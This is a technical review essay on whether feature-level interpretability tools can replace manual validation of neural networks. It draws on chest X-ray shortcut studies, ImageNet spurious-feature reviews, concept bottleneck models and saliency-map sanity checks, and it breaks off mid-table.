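# Feature-Level Highlighting Tools for Validating Neural Networks: How Far They Can Replace Examination by Hand

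## What validating a neural network involves and what people examine by hand

A feature-level highlighting tool lists the features that a neural network's output depends on, so that the person approving the network can judge a short list instead of examining its inputs one at a time. A feature is a property of inputs that a person can tell apart from others and that the network represents internally, such as a chest drain, a watermark, striped fur or a flattering tone. Many papers call this a "concept". Researchers have built these tools mostly for image classifiers and, more recently, for language models, the networks behind chatbots. How far the tools can replace examination by hand depends on what people do by hand and how much of what matters they catch.

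### Why a high test score is not enough

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an X-ray, into one or more output scores, such as a number between 0 and 1 for "collapsed lung". It does this in layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer before it and computes new ones, called activations. A neuron is a single unit within a layer and produces one activation. A training algorithm determines the network's formulas by running the network on many labelled examples, comparing its scores with the right answers, and repeatedly adjusting its internal settings to reduce the error. Developers then measure how well the trained network does on a test set, which is a set of examples they kept out of training.

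That procedure does not examine why the network gives its answers. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that training does not favor either of two features that reduce the training error equally well. Suppose one feature is a sign of the disease and the other merely accompanies the disease in the data. The network may depend on either or on a mixture of both. In a test set from the same hospitals, the second feature still accompanies the disease, so the score is high in any case. Researchers call the accompanying feature a shortcut, or a spurious feature, and the legitimate evidence a core feature.

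Chest drains show how this goes wrong. A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall, and the tube is visible on X-rays. X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore very often show a drain, though the patient has the drain only because someone has already diagnosed the condition.

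Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested a network that another researcher had trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest films. A radiologist examined the network's errors by eye and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the pneumothorax films in the test set for drains and computed the AUC separately for those with and without one. The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax films in the test set contained a drain, the overall figure mostly reflects patients whom doctors had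 already treated. An untreated collapsed lung can kill and a treated one is usually benign, so the network did worst on the patients for whom an automatic reading would matter most.

Other studies have found the same pattern. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained networks on a different public collection, CheXpert, and measured an AUC of 0.85 when every pneumothorax film in the test had a drain and 0.77 when none had. On films from the collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used, the same networks did worse and the gap was wider, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.66. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet, a chest X-ray classifier, did poorly on pneumothorax without a drain and notably better as the share of patients with a drain rose. The shortcut can also be mistaken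 for sex bias. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently for men and women, but in *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains.

A more recent result looks milder but probably should not reassure anyone. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied MedCLIP, a network trained jointly on X-rays and medical text, and got an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But their group with drains includes 10,494 films without pneumothorax and 1,692 with it. Within that group, the presence of a drain does not help distinguish patients with pneumothorax from those without, so even a network that relied heavily on drains could show a small gap. The drain labels are also unreliable. For patients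 without pneumothorax, they came from an automatic classifier, and of five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected by eye, three were labelled "no drain" although a drain was plainly visible.

The shortcut is avoidable. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) describe a system that first outlines the lungs, then classifies the film along with the patches most likely to show a collapse. They report comparable performance with and without tubes. A reviewer who has only the overall test score therefore cannot tell whether a model has the flaw.

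Validation means checking, before or during deployment, that a network not only scores well on a test set but also does its task for acceptable reasons and will do so in use. The reviewer is the person who does this checking.

### What reviewers look at

People who examine a network by hand mostly look at its mistakes. For *VibE*, Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven computer-vision engineers at a technology company about how they analyse errors. The engineers start from the summary metrics, pick out inputs on which the network does badly, and study them singly or in groups until they have a guess about the cause. One engineer was working on a network that finds food in photographs and did badly on burgers. The burger pictures it got wrong all had other dishes in the background, but the pictures alone did not show whether the cause was the fries, the bread, both or neither.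 Another engineer described spending one to two hours handpicking images with a particular facial feature and listing their file numbers. The engineers seldom tested their guesses, and often went straight to changing the network or the data to see whether the metrics improved.

That last habit matters more than the lost hours, because an untested guess from a handful of pictures can easily be a coincidence. The team confirmed the radiologist's guess about drains by labelling the films and counting. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that even a careful review of errors depends on whether the auditor recognises the pattern, and that rare but dangerous kinds of case may never appear among the cases reviewed. Alternatively, experts can list every subgroup that could matter beforehand and label the test set accordingly, but this takes far more labour and misses any subgroup they did not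 think of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used a simple clustering algorithm to sort the pneumothorax films into groups. Drains appeared in 17% of the films in a group with many errors and 84% of those in a group with few. A person still has to look at the groups to see what sets them apart.

Reviewers also sample inputs that the network got right, though usually later. In the user study in *ESCAPE* (2023), four participants looked first at the network's high-confidence errors, then at its other errors, and last at its correct predictions. This order is better suited to fixing errors than to finding shortcuts, because a network that relies on drains is right about most patients who have one. The drain therefore appears in many of the correct predictions, where reviewers aren't looking for a problem, while in the missed cases they would have to notice that it is absent.

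Some practitioners keep a private collection of inputs that they know well and run each new network on it. The survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) compares this to unit tests in ordinary software. *ActiVis* (2017) describes engineers and data scientists at Facebook who followed single examples through a network in this way, and notes that going through them one by one can be tedious. One of three experts interviewed for *iSEA* (2022), a tool for analysing the errors of text classifiers, expected to spend most of the time on individual examples.

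Reviewers can also look beyond inputs and outputs in two ways. They can use a heat map, or saliency map, which marks the pixels or words in one input that influenced one output, and judge whether the marked region is a reasonable place for the evidence to be. Or they can examine a single neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and trying to work out what those inputs share. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* that investigating individual neurons or predictions by hand does not scale to large networks and datasets.

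With language models, people examine the transcript, the written record of what a user asked and what the model answered. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Twelve of them begin with what they call vibe checks, typing things in and seeing whether the answers feel right. One used a large spreadsheet, with the same prompt for each fictional character and a mark out of ten for each reply, but still said that in the end it came down to vibes. Fifteen brought in experts, such as lawyers to check legal answers. Thirteen had also tried automated tests, but found none as reliable as they wanted. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), a study of product teams at Microsoft, gives a reason: many different answers to the same request may be equally acceptable, so there is often no answer key. In its survey,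 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort in judging outputs. (Van der Maden and colleagues misreport this figure as a share of the teams' effort.) Half the respondents had tried using a second language model as the judge. Some interviewees found such judges inconsistent, and teams had people check the verdicts.

Reading transcripts, like looking at the burger pictures, can reveal a mistake without revealing its cause. The builders whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed could often tell that an answer was bad but not whether the prompt, the documents the product had retrieved, or the model itself had caused the problem.

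For *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) asked practitioners why they still work by hand when software for debugging networks exists. They received 228 sign-ups, discarded those that failed an attention check, and asked some of the rest to describe a debugging experience in writing. They have so far interviewed four people, all academic researchers, one of whom had also worked in industry. The interviewees used Comet ML and Weights & Biases, which record and plot what happens during training, and Checklist, a testing tool. They also used print statements, their own scripts that log every failure in a table, and code written by ChatGPT.

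Zohra and Johnson report that the interviewees inspected networks manually because no available tool covers the whole job. Existing tools mostly support building and training a network, and they often show that something is wrong without showing why. One interviewee found the Checklist documentation so full of its own jargon that following it took a lot of note-taking, and another could not rely on Weights & Biases because of sanctions on Iran. The interviewees also did not want to automate everything. One argued that the more an integrated tool is meant to do, the more assumptions it has to make, and the sooner one of them fails.

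Zohra and Johnson interviewed only four academics and call their findings preliminary. Much of what the four describe is also closer to routine debugging than to validation, such as fixing data in the wrong shape or numbers that grow too large during training. But the interviews agree with those of Yuan and colleagues that current tools are better at locating a failure than at explaining it.

### What a feature-level highlighting tool adds

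Such a tool gives the reviewer four things for each entry on its list: the feature itself, as located in the network; a name for it; examples of inputs, or parts of inputs, in which it is strongly present; and a measure of how much the output depends on it. For example, SemanticLens, built by Dreyer and colleagues, takes a component of the network, such as a neuron, and collects the image patches that activate it most. It then labels the component using a second network trained on images and text, and computes a relevance score for the component's contribution to a prediction.

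In an invented case, a network gives a chest film a score of 0.93 for collapsed lung. The patient does have a collapsed lung, and a drain is in place. Because the network's answer is right, a reviewer would not find the film on a list of errors.

The heat map has a bright patch on the left side of the chest, where the drain enters and the edge of the collapsed lung also runs. The reviewer knows which part of the image influenced the network but has to guess whether the influence came from the drain or the lung edge.

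A probe is a small classifier trained on the network's activations to detect one feature chosen in advance. Our reviewer already suspects drains, so she has gathered a few hundred films with and without them and trained a probe on the resulting activations. For this film, the probe returns "drain present" with near certainty. The activations therefore contain information about the drain, but the probe doesn't show whether that information contributed to the 0.93. A reviewer who had never thought of drains would also not have trained the probe.

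The feature-level tool returns a list:

| Feature | Name | Examples | Score with the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 212 | tube across the chest | 12 patches, each with a tube | 0.38 |
| No. 47 | lung edge with empty space beyond it | 12 patches of collapsed lungs | 0.81 |
| No. 305 | letter "R" in the corner | 12 patches with the marker | 0.93 |

The reviewer checks that the patches fit the names and sees that the score collapses without the tube but drops only a little without the lung edge. One film is limited evidence, so the next step would be to get the same figures for many films. But the reviewer now has a specific suspicion and did not need to start with one. The step from such a list to a verdict can also be automated. Fel and colleagues, for instance, automate the identification of spurious features in a chest X-ray classifier.

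In the last row, the network detects the "R" marker (feature 305 is active on this film), but removing the marker does not change the score. The feature is encoded, meaning that the activations contain it, but it is not used, meaning that the output does not depend on it. Confusing the two leads to false alarms. Fel and colleagues give the example of a network that screens résumés. It may well represent the applicant's gender, which is not a fault in itself. The fault would be a score that changes when only the gender on the résumé changes. As Dreyer and colleagues note, a linear probe (the simplest kind) detects only that a network encodes something. Reading the résumé does not help either, because the page does not show whether the score depended on gender. Finding out requires changing the input or the feature inside the network and checking whether the output changes.

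## The case for reviewing features instead of individual inputs

The list in the X-ray example described a single film, and a reviewer who had to read such a list for every film would save no work. Feature-level review is meant to let her judge each feature once instead. The argument for it has three premises: a network reuses a limited number of features across many inputs, a person can judge a feature from a few examples, and that judgment applies to every input where the feature appears. If all three hold, the work grows with the number of features rather than the number of inputs, so doubling the number of films would not add to the reviewing.

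### What would make the premises false

Reviewing features can save work because image classifiers seem to rely, at least mainly, on features that many inputs share, which leaves fewer features than inputs to review. The best-studied case is ImageNet, a public collection of photographs with 1,000 classes and about 1,300 training images in each. ResNet-50, a common network for it, computes the scores for all 1,000 classes from the same 2,048 neurons in its second-to-last layer. One of those neurons apparently responds to mountains. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) reports that this neuron is a core feature for "valley" and "volcano" but a spurious one for "marmot" and "ski".

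A reviewer has to judge each neuron separately for each class. This nearly defeats the case for reviewing features, because 2,048 neurons times 1,000 classes makes about two million pairs, which is more than the number of training images. Reviewing features saves work only if a few neurons account for most of each class's score. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) gives some evidence that they do. It describes ImageNet networks whose last layer was rebuilt to use as few features as possible. About 20 per class were enough for an accurate classifier, and classifiers of toxic comments needed fewer than ten. In an ordinary ResNet-50, however, the other two thousand neurons still add small amounts to every score.

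A few examples are not enough to judge a feature if they have several things in common, if the neuron responds to unrelated things (a polysemantic unit), or if the property has no particular location in the image. Singla and Feizi (2021) concede in *Salient ImageNet* that their method may miss signals such as gender or race because these have no particular location. People also have to agree on what they are judging. In a trial run, Singla and Feizi told workers that a feature was spurious if removing it would not change what the object was. The workers then marked dogs' limbs as spurious, since a dog without visible legs is still recognisably a dog. Singla and Feizi changed the question to whether the feature was part of the object.

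A verdict on a feature would not carry over to other images if the neuron responded to one thing in the five images that activate it most and to something else in the next two hundred, or if the same feature deserved different verdicts in different images. Singla and colleagues give an example of the second problem, a photograph in which most of a matchstick lies outside the frame. The flame counts as spurious for "matchstick", but here it is decent evidence of a match, and the network gets the answer right because of it.

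### What the review of ImageNet cost

Singla and Feizi reviewed 232 ImageNet classes feature by feature, and Singla and colleagues later extended the work to all 1,000. They started from a ResNet-50 trained on images altered to mislead it. Such training lowers accuracy but makes single neurons easier to interpret.

Then they chose which neurons to show. For each class they took the training images that the network assigned to it and computed, for every neuron:

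importance for the class = mean activation over those images × weight from the neuron to the class score

A neuron with a mean activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the class score on average. The five most important neurons were kept for each class.

The judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each class and neuron, a worker saw the five images that activated the neuron most, with heat maps showing where it was active, and altered copies of the images that exaggerated whatever the neuron responds to. The worker also saw a definition of the class and three ordinary photographs of it. The worker then decided whether the highlighted area was part of the object, a separate object or the background, and had to give a reason. In the first round, workers mentioned the highlighted regions more than 1,200 times in their reasons and the exaggerated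 copies 29 times, so any weakness in the heat maps probably affects the verdicts.

Five workers judged each class-feature pair. If at least three chose "separate object" or "background", the feature counted as spurious for that class, and if most chose "part of the object", it counted as core. (The worker numbers in an appendix on the first round imply only one judgement per pair, but the appendix also prints five workers' reasons for single pairs, so five is almost certainly right.) The 1,000 classes gave 5,000 pairs, of which 4,370 were core and 630 spurious. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were in 15 classes.

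Singla and colleagues had five workers judge each of the 5,000 pairs, with five images per pair. That comes to 125,000 image views, about a tenth of the number of images in the training set, which has about 1.3 million. A single annotator judging every pair would look at 25,000 images, 52 times fewer than the training set contains. The reduction with five workers is also 52-fold, but only if five people would otherwise have looked at every training image. Workers then checked whether the verdicts carried over. This check used 15 images per pair and again five workers, so it took three times as many views as the original verdicts.

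| Task | Image views, one annotator | Image views, five annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Look at every training image | 1,300,000 | 6,500,000 |
| Judge 5,000 class-feature pairs | 25,000 | 125,000 |
| Check carry-over for every pair | 75,000 | 375,000 |

Even with the check included, reviewing features instead of individual inputs reduces the work by a factor of 13 if both methods use the same number of people per item. If five workers check each pair but only one person looks at each training image, the factor is only 2.6. Checking only a sample of the pairs would recover most of the difference.

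The review was cheap. Workers earned $0.10 a task, or about $8 an hour, which implies about 45 seconds a task. The 25,000 verdicts therefore took some 310 hours and cost $2,500 in wages, excluding the carry-over check.

In practice, though, reviewers look at errors and samples, so a more realistic comparison is with a random sample of 25,000 images, or 25 per class. If a shortcut appears in 15% of a class's images, about four of those 25 would contain it. The reviewer might well notice it but, as with the burger pictures, could not tell whether the network used it. The feature list has an advantage over a sample of equal size because it starts from what the network computes. The number of views it requires also stays the same if the collection grows tenfold, as long as the larger collection brings no new features.

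### How far a verdict carries

Singla and colleagues extended each verdict to the 260 training images in the class that most activated the neuron, a fifth of the class. To check the result, workers viewed heat maps for 15 of these images, including the five with the weakest activation, and said whether all the maps highlighted the same thing. Most workers said yes for 95.26% of the class-neuron pairs, though an appendix describes a stricter rule that required at least four of the five workers to agree. The rate was 96.48% for core features (4,216 of 4,370) and 86.83% for spurious ones (547 of 630).

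About one spurious verdict in eight failed the check, compared with one core verdict in 28. This is a problem for validation because people act on the spurious verdicts, which failed more often. For about one in eight spurious features that a developer removes or penalises on all 260 images, some of those images may not show the feature at all.

Singla and colleagues do not explain the gap, but it may arise because spurious features appear in fewer images than core ones. A core feature, such as a bird's head, is in nearly every image of its class. Bird feeders, which are a spurious feature, are visible in only about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird images, or roughly 195 out of 1,300. Some of the 260 images that most strongly activate a feeder neuron would therefore have no visible feeder, and the neuron would have to be responding to something else in them, perhaps part of a feeder or a flower.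 The results of the earlier round fit this explanation, since Singla and Feizi spread each verdict to only 65 images and 152 of 160 spurious features (95%) passed. The two rounds covered different classes and showed workers different numbers of images, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a reviewer need not use a fixed number of images. Singla and Feizi recommend comparing the strongest and weakest images in the set and adjusting its size until both show the same thing.

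The check tests only whether the neuron keeps responding to the same thing, so a wrong verdict could easily pass it. It also leaves out the four fifths of each class that activate the neuron less.

Where verdicts do carry over, they are useful for many more images than anyone looked at. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) scores each image by averaging the activations of its class's spurious features, and so ranks every image in the class after a single pass through the network. Accuracy was 10 to 30% lower on images without the spurious cues than on images with them. The size of this gap depended much more on the class than on the network.

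Only part of a verdict on a feature carries over to a different network. Whether water is legitimate evidence for a duck does not depend on the network, but each network's reliance on the water has to be measured separately. Singla and Feizi measured reliance by adding noise to the marked regions. For the class "drake", an ordinary ResNet-50 lost at least 41.5 points of accuracy when the noise covered any of the spurious regions, such as the water, and at most 4.6 points when it covered a core region, such as the bird's head. In the extended study, noise over one spurious feature of the three-toed sloth lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 64.6 points and that of a vision transformer, which has a different design, by only 4.6.

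Newer evidence suggests that some classes cause trouble for many networks. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) found ImageNet classes in which many images led several different transformers to rely heavily on non-core features. The authors take this as a sign of flaws in the dataset. A list of suspicious features made for one network is therefore a good starting point for reviewing the next, but not a complete review.

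### A second search of the same collection

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched ImageNet again with a different way of extracting features. They look for combinations of neurons instead of single ones. For each training image of a class, they multiply every neuron's activation by its weight for that class, which gives the neuron's contribution to the score. Principal component analysis then finds the patterns in which these contributions vary most from image to image. If some hummingbird pictures contain a feeder and others do not, the neurons that respond to feeders tend to rise and fall together, and the analysis can pick them out as one component. The class score for an image x is then a sum over components:

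class score = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + α₂₀₄₈(x)

Each α is the amount that one component adds to or subtracts from the score.

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variation. They generated an image for each component, starting from plain grey and changing it to make the component's α as large as possible. They then kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. This favours features that can trigger the class by themselves, which they call harmful spurious features. For example, a bird feeder is a harmful feature if the network classifies an image of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird".

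A machine-learning researcher then looked at the generated image, five training images and heat maps for each component. Reviewing the ten components of one class took about 45 seconds, and all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these and removed any they disagreed with, which left 322 in 233 classes. Thirteen hours for ImageNet hardly supports the claim in *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025), which proposes an automatic replacement for human labelling of spurious features, that such labelling has extremely high labour costs. Chest films would cost more per hour to review because they would need radiologists.

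Neuhaus and colleagues' search found shortcuts that *Salient ImageNet* had missed, including feeders for hummingbirds, eucalyptus and other plants for koalas, graffiti for freight cars and forest for mountain bikes. *Salient ImageNet* seems to have missed them mainly because some of its neurons duplicated others. Three of the top five neurons for "badger" had the same five strongest images, so the workers had judged one feature three times. Principal components are at right angles to one another, which makes such repeats less common. Neuhaus and colleagues still found a more varied set of features when they ran their method on the same network that Singla and Feizi had used and looked at only five components per class.

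Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, from 100 of the spurious features they found. The earlier work reports no spurious features for 46 of the test set's 100 classes. This comparison favors the newer method, because the classes come from its own findings. The earlier work lists spurious features in 357 classes and the newer one in 233, so there are at least 124 classes where only the earlier work reports any. Some of this difference comes from the newer work's stricter definition of harm, but neither list is complete.

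Duplicates also show how reliable the human verdicts are. For "groom", four of the top five neurons picked out nearly the same images, yet the majority of workers labelled three of them spurious and one core, with three of the four votes split 3 to 2. *Black Sheep in the Herd* describes human labelling as subjective as well as expensive, and these votes support the point about subjectivity. Neuhaus and colleagues required both of their labellers to agree, which guards against false alarms but may also discard real shortcuts.

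The strongest part of Neuhaus and colleagues' work is the test on real photographs. For each of the 100 features, they collected 75 images that show the feature without the object, such as feeders with no hummingbird. If a network ignored the feature, it would always score real test images of the class higher than these, for an AUC of 1. The ResNet-50 used in the search had a mean AUC of 0.630. More accurate networks did better, and the best of those that sort images into the 1,000 classes reached about 0.92, but results for some classes remained poor. For "puck", a large and much more accurate network labelled all 75 images a puck, although none showed one. These numbers do not measure how often the networks fail in ordinary use, because the test included only images that had already fooled at least two of four networks.

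They also used the verdicts to repair networks. Their method, SpuFix, sets a spurious component's contribution to zero whenever it would raise the class score, so one verdict applies to every future input without retraining. The mean AUC of the ResNet-50 rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. On ten flag pictures without a flagpole, which they had collected without using the network, the number of "flagpole" answers fell from seven to none. For hummingbirds it fell only from six to three. *Corner Cases* (2025) cautions that less is known about how well such fixes work when the size or position of the object changes.

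### Building the named features in from the start

One objection is that reviewers should not have to extract features from a network at all. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and that developers should build interpretable models from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and casts doubt on whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

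The best-known attempt to do this for networks is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020. One part of the model computes a value for each feature on a fixed list, and a second part computes the answer from those values alone. A model for chest films might first estimate "lung edge visible" and "drain present", and then derive "collapsed lung" from the two. The reviewer knows the whole list before training starts. If a value is wrong, she can correct it and see how the answer changes.

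However, the labelling takes a lot of work. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes the method, every training example has a label for every feature. A list of 50 features for ImageNet would require 65 million labels, and that number would grow with the number of inputs, which feature-level review is supposed to avoid.

Feature names may also be misleading. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two features, "is a 3" and "is a 4". True yes-or-no values for those features would settle the answer only for 3s and 4s. The other eight digits are half odd and half even, so the model could do no better than chance on them, and its overall accuracy should be about 60%. It did much better because the values were numbers between yes and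 no, and the second part of the model could use other information in them, such as a slightly higher "is a 3" value for some digits. Researchers call this leakage.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible from the true feature values. A model that scored 85% on the digit task would have a leakage of 25 points. Leakage also undermines the reviewer's corrections, because replacing a leaky value with the true one deletes the hidden information too, and accuracy can fall. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate feature values can leak, so testing how well the model detects each feature doesn't rule leakage out. Forcing every value to be 0 or 1 restricts what hidden information can get through, but the model is then limited by the features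 on its list. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the choice of features fundamentally limits the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

If the developers of the chest-film model never thought of drains, "drain present" would not be on the list, and information about drains could leak into the value for "lung edge visible". To find that out, a reviewer would have to look at what that value responds to in real films, which is feature-level review. So a bottleneck model gives her a better starting point, but she still has to do the work. Rudin's advice is still good where a short list of known features is enough to do the task well, but it doesn't help someone who has to approve a network that another company has already built.

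### The sixth feature

A harder objection to answer is that reviewing only five features per class misses any spurious feature ranked sixth or lower. The case for reviewing features depends on leaving out most class-feature pairs, but the evidence suggests that five features per class is too few. Singla and Feizi found spurious features at every rank from one to five, with more of them at ranks four and five. Nothing suggests that there are none after rank five, and Singla and Feizi say that a thorough analysis may need more than five features per class.

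Reviewing more features per class is affordable. Twenty per class, which was enough for an accurate last layer, would make 20,000 pairs. Five workers per pair at the same pay would take 1,250 hours in total and cost $10,000. A researcher working as fast as the one who labelled components for Neuhaus and colleagues, at about 4.5 seconds each, would take 25 hours. But reviewing more of the ranking is not always the best use of that time. If three of the first five neurons show the same badgers, the next fifteen may include more repeats, and the feeder was found through a better choice of components.

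Ranking features by their mean contribution also pushes rare shortcuts down the list. Suppose a watermark adds 10 to the class score but appears in 2% of the images. Its mean contribution is 0.2, so it ranks below a patch of fur that adds 0.5 to every image. Yet the watermark may determine the prediction wherever it appears, and even a longer list ranked by mean could miss it. A reviewer who worries about such cases can also rank features by their largest contribution to any single image, but this produces more pairs to judge and more false alarms.

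## What heat maps show and what they leave to the reviewer

In the ImageNet review, workers justified their verdicts mostly by citing what the heat maps highlighted. A heat map is much easier to produce than a list of features, since it requires only the network and one input. If reviewers could rely on heat maps alone, they would have little need for feature-level tools.

### How three kinds of heat map work

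A gradient map rates each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would change the class score:

map value at a pixel = ∂(class score) / ∂(pixel value)

In a gradient heat map, each pixel's value is the change in the network's score divided by the very small change in brightness that caused it. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the "collapsed lung" score by 0.002, the pixel's value is 0.2. A single backward pass through the network gives the values for all pixels.

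Gradient maps tend to be noisy, and they measure the effect of a small change, which is not always what a reviewer wants to know. If a drain has already pushed the score close to its maximum, brightening the drain slightly may hardly change the score, so the drain looks unimportant on the map. Several variants are meant to fix these problems. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with different random noise. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a series of images that runs from a blank picture to the real one, and multiplies the result by the image. Guided Backprop sets negative values to zero at each step of the backward pass.

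Grad-CAM uses the activations of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one. Such a layer scans the image with a set of filters, and each filter produces a coarse grid of activations, one for each region of the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in a grid and uses that average as the grid's weight:

map = positive part of (weight₁ × grid₁ + weight₂ × grid₂ + …)

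A filter that responds to tubes and raises the "collapsed lung" score gets a positive weight, so the map is bright wherever that filter is active. The map has only as many cells as the grid, 7 by 7 in an ordinary ResNet-50, and software stretches it to the size of the image.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, point out that a gradient describes how the score varies around an image and does not explain the score itself. They use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the pixels. LRP starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. Each neuron passes its share of the score, called its relevance, to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

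relevance of neuron i = sum over all neurons j in the next layer of (contribution of i to j ÷ all contributions to j) × relevance of j

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and received 2 from one neuron and 1 from another. It passes 0.4 back to the first and 0.2 to the second. Each neuron passes back all of its relevance, so the pixel values add up to the score.

### A location, for one input

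All these methods mark where the evidence is, but the reviewer has to work out what it is. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) shows an LRP map for a network that estimates where a driver is looking. The map marks the pupil and part of the eyelid, which is where an engineer would want the evidence to be. But if the network's answer were wrong, the map would not show whether the lid covered too much of the pupil or the gaze was close to the border between two directions, both of which turned out to be common causes of error.

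Each heat map also covers only one input. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *SAFE*, object that engineers using heat maps have to inspect every failure separately, when the purpose is to find the situations in which a network tends to fail. In the ImageNet review, a verdict on one feature could apply to hundreds of images. With heat maps, a reviewer who has twice as many films has twice as many maps to check.

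### Maps that hardly depend on the network

A map can also look convincing without reflecting anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and checking whether its maps changed. They mainly tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, but also used smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

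They ran a second test on the smaller networks, shuffling the labels of the training images and training a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. If its maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot be showing how the images relate to those labels.

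Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Maps from Guided Backprop and from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. In the integrated gradients maps, a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, no longer correlated with those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

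The choice of measure matters too. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, but when they compared maps on Inception v3 using SSIM, a score for how alike two pictures look, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backprop's did.

Some of these methods mostly trace edges in the image. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, yet its pictures look strikingly like those of Guided Backprop. Adebayo and colleagues used a tiny network with a single 3-by-3 filter to explain why this can happen. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which neighbouring positions activate it. The activation pattern is constant across an even surface but changes at an edge, so edges stand out whatever the filter has learned.

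Methods that multiply the gradient by the image can copy the input more directly, because multiplying an image by random numbers gives a noisy version of the same image. These methods include integrated gradients and, for some networks, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). A reviewer may easily accept the outlines of objects as an explanation, because people expect the evidence to be there.

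Later work complicated this finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified produced different maps when the weights were randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of the check also depends on the images. On pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backprop marked the right object and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed, so the check gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

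Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of its own image classifier and found that the maps changed a great deal. It takes this as a sign that the maps mark what the model uses, but the test shows only that the maps depend on the network in some way. They may still mark the wrong pixels.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Researchers can test whether heat maps mark the right pixels by planting a shortcut, because they then know what the network relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The hand X-rays were sorted into five classes of bone age, and the researchers added a hospital tag to those of children before puberty. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred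 the background. They called a network flawed if adding the shortcut to other images made it choose the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

They then compared maps by SSIM. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one and anything above 0.75 a strong one. An ideal map for a flawed network would mark the tag and nothing else. The averages for the hand films were:

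| Method | Flawed network, tagged films: resemblance to the ideal map | Sound network, tagged films: resemblance to the ideal map | Films without a tag: resemblance between the two networks' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
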